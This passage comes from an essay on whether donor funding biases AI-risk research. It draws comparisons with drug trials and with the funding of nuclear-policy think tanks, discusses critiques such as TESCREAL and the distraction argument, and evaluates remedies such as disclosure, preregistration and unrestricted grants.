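The figure of 1.27 doesn't carry over to AI, because a drug company always wants its drug to look good, while the funders of AI-risk work want different things. A company that pays Apollo would rather hear that its model is safe. A foundation set up to reduce AI risk may find it easier to hear that the risk is large, because that makes its grants look worthwhile. Someone could still apply the method to AI by collecting several hundred evaluations of AI models, sorting them by payer and comparing the verdicts on the same models. Good technique doesn't rule out influence here either,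 since an evaluator can run a test flawlessly after a client has excluded the awkward question.

Nuclear policy is closer to AI risk in subject and size. Egeland and Pelopidas (2022), in *No such thing as a free donation?*, examined the donors of 45 leading foreign-policy think tanks. They report that all 45 took money from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapons or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. Companies funded 58% of the think tanks, governments funded 91%, and 56% had funding from both. Those percentages imply that 93% took money from at least one of the two sources, not all 45. The article doesn't explain the discrepancy, but on either figure more than nine in ten took such money.

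Donor lists alone can't show influence, so the researchers also interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who managed grants. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. One said a director had cancelled a project under pressure from its main funder. Another said a think tank had closed after a government withdrew its money over critical work on deterrence. A former grant manager at a foreign ministry said recipients knew they could lose their next grant for being "very disloyal".

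Egeland and Pelopidas nevertheless think that direct censorship is fairly rare and that funders matter most by deciding who gets to work in the field. Their interviews make this plausible but can't show how common either kind of influence is. The researchers found some interviewees through others, which may have led them towards people with grievances, and they did not compare what differently funded think tanks wrote. Nobody has published even this much evidence about AI-risk organisations. We would learn more about self-censorship from a dozen confidential interviews with former staff and grantmakers, which would be cheap, than from another list of grants.

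Nuclear analysts also had few other places to work, since hardly anyone wanted to fund criticism of deterrence. AI researchers have more choice in one respect, because AI companies and philanthropists worried about AI want different conclusions. A researcher who decides that the danger is exaggerated can probably find a job in the industry. An evaluator who wants to stay independent of both groups has fewer options.

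### Three criticisms and the replies

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, made the complaint about donors in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022). She argued that effective altruism, a largely white and male movement, was driving the research agenda in AI and adding to a race to build harmful systems.

This goes too far as a description of AI research in general. An earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), covered 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, and many others covered attacks on models or the safe control of robots and similar machines. These are ordinary engineering problems in existing systems. But the search ended in November 2023 and left out the forums and most of the unreviewed papers where donor-funded researchers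 publish. The review shows that AI safety is a wider subject than the donors' version of it, but not how far donors steer the organisations they fund.

Gebru's complaint is stronger for those organisations, because the concentration index shows their 2025 funding was as concentrated as if it came from about two equal funders. They usually reply that nobody else offered them money. Open Philanthropy even provided part of the money for the $20 million programme on safe AI that the US National Science Foundation opened in 2023. AI ethics has its own donors. Ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced in 2025 that they would spend $500 million over five years on making AI serve people. That is about $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

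Scarce funding explains why a group took the money, but it doesn't make the group less dependent on it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that by developing their ideas outside universities, AI safety researchers avoided academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is criticism from people who don't rely on the same donors.

Another criticism is that talk of catastrophe serves the AI companies, because it makes their products sound immensely powerful and may draw attention away from harms they are causing now. Roytburg and Miller call the second claim the "distraction argument". It holds that money, talent and attention are limited, so a focus on speculative dangers postpones justice for people whom AI already hurts.

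The groups' record on legislation is the best evidence against the idea that they serve the industry. The Center for AI Safety's action fund and Encode sponsored SB 1047, the Californian bill that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The industry-backed group Leading the Future later spent millions opposing Alex Bores over a similar law. Groups that served the industry would be unlikely to provoke such opposition. But companies don't all want the same thing, and strict rules may suit Anthropic better than its rivals.

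In a study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one version of the distraction argument by showing more than 10,000 people in the US and Britain different news headlines about AI. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The experiments measured only public opinion, though, and legislators with limited time or foundations with fixed budgets may still have to choose between these concerns.

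Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres set out the most sweeping criticism, which concerns where the ideas came from, in a 2024 special issue of the journal *First Monday* that also included Ahmed's study. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a broader claim about the special issue's subject, that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their mainstream publications.

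Gebru and Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that superintelligent machines will soon transform the world), cosmism (a philosophy of expansion into space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share members, donors and a vision of a vast, technologically enhanced future, and that this vision descends from twentieth-century eugenics. They think the vision explains why so many people believe humanity must build artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do almost any intellectual task. They add that nobody can test such a loosely defined system for safety, and urge researchers to build systems for specific tasks instead.

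The historical links are real, as the early years of the World Transhumanist Association and MIRI show, but the seven movements disagreed about a great deal. In a 2023 reply to an earlier version of the argument, James Hughes, who once ran the association, and Eli Sennesh said it resembled a conspiracy theory and ignored the left-wing futurists who had held many of the same ideas. An idea's origins are also poor evidence of whether it is true. To show that inherited ideas affect conclusions, a critic would have to find a step in an argument that depends on them. A calculation that gives great weight to trillions of possible future people depends on longtermist premises, but Righetti's estimate for GovAI of deaths from AI-assisted epidemics does not, because it counts people who might die within a year.

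Concern has also spread to people outside the original circle. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Its signatories included Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Donors fund the institute, so the statement is partly a product of their money, but Bannon's views are hard to attribute to transhumanism or to a grant.

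### Which remedies have been tested?

| Remedy | What it could help with | What it leaves open | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Spotting possible influence of any kind | The influence itself | Experiments in other fields, with mixed results |
| Several funders | Self-censorship | Funders may share a view or a source of wealth | Divided opinions in interviews |
| Endowment or large reserves | Self-censorship; choice of question | The first donor still chose the recipient | Individual cases |
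| Unrestricted grants | Choice of question | The grantee may want a renewal | Individual cases |
| Publication rights | Altered or buried findings | Questions that nobody was allowed to study | Indirect evidence from medical trials |
| Recusal | Biased decisions by one person | A view that everyone in the room shares | No known test on AI-risk organisations |

Disclosure is the most popular remedy. The Quincy Institute (2025), a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, wants Congress to require nonprofits that try to influence policy to name corporate and government donors who give more than $10,000. It also wants think tanks to end "pay-to-play research" and journalists to report their sources' conflicts of interest. As worded, the disclosure rule would not cover most AI-risk funding, which comes from foundations and individuals.

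Experiments suggest that disclosure helps some readers. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave American doctors summaries of invented drug trials and varied the stated funder. The doctors trusted a trial less and were less willing to prescribe the drug when the stated funder was a company. They marked down even well-designed trials, so they may have been relying on the funder's name instead of judging the work.

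Disclosure can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough. An AI-risk organisation that names its donors could likewise feel freer to slant its conclusions in their favour.

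Readers also can't tell from a disclosed tie alone which way it might bias the work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh disclose that Kasirzadeh is affiliated with Google DeepMind and has received a grant from Schmidt Sciences, which funds AI safety. A suspicious reader could use those facts to predict a bias towards either field.

There is better evidence for making researchers commit to their measures in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large American heart-disease trials from before and after 2000, when researchers began to register their main measure publicly before starting. In the earlier period 17 of 30 trials found a benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things changed over those years, and the trials had public funding, so the comparison doesn't directly test whether registration protects research from sponsors' influence. An AI evaluator could still copy the practice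 by publishing its tests and its threshold for concern before it sees a model. A right to publish would then be more useful, because readers would notice a missing result. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors gives some support for paying evaluators from a common pool.

One of Egeland and Pelopidas's interviewees thought that having several funders made researchers freer, but another said that trying to please them all reduced the work to a bland consensus. Another analyst felt safer because the main funder could not easily withdraw its money, which is an argument for long grants and endowments. Similarly, MIRI's reserves allowed it to abandon its old research programme without first asking donors. However, an endowment can also let a group persist in a mistake.

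Recusal is difficult in a field this small. GovAI's published rules kept people with strong conflicts of interest out of decisions, but this works only if someone without a conflict knows enough to decide. Egeland and Pelopidas describe a stricter solution in *Nuclear weapons stakeholders threaten independent analysis*. The research programme that Pelopidas directs refuses money from anyone with a stake in nuclear weapons. METR's ban on money from AI companies is the nearest equivalent, but many AI-risk groups would have to close if they also refused donors whose wealth depends on AI shares.

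Unrestricted grants would be the easiest remedy to test. In its next call for technical proposals, Coefficient Giving could choose recipients as usual, then randomly select some who may change their research subject without asking permission. Two years later, outside reviewers who did not know which grants were unrestricted could compare what the two groups had studied and how often they had disagreed with their funder.
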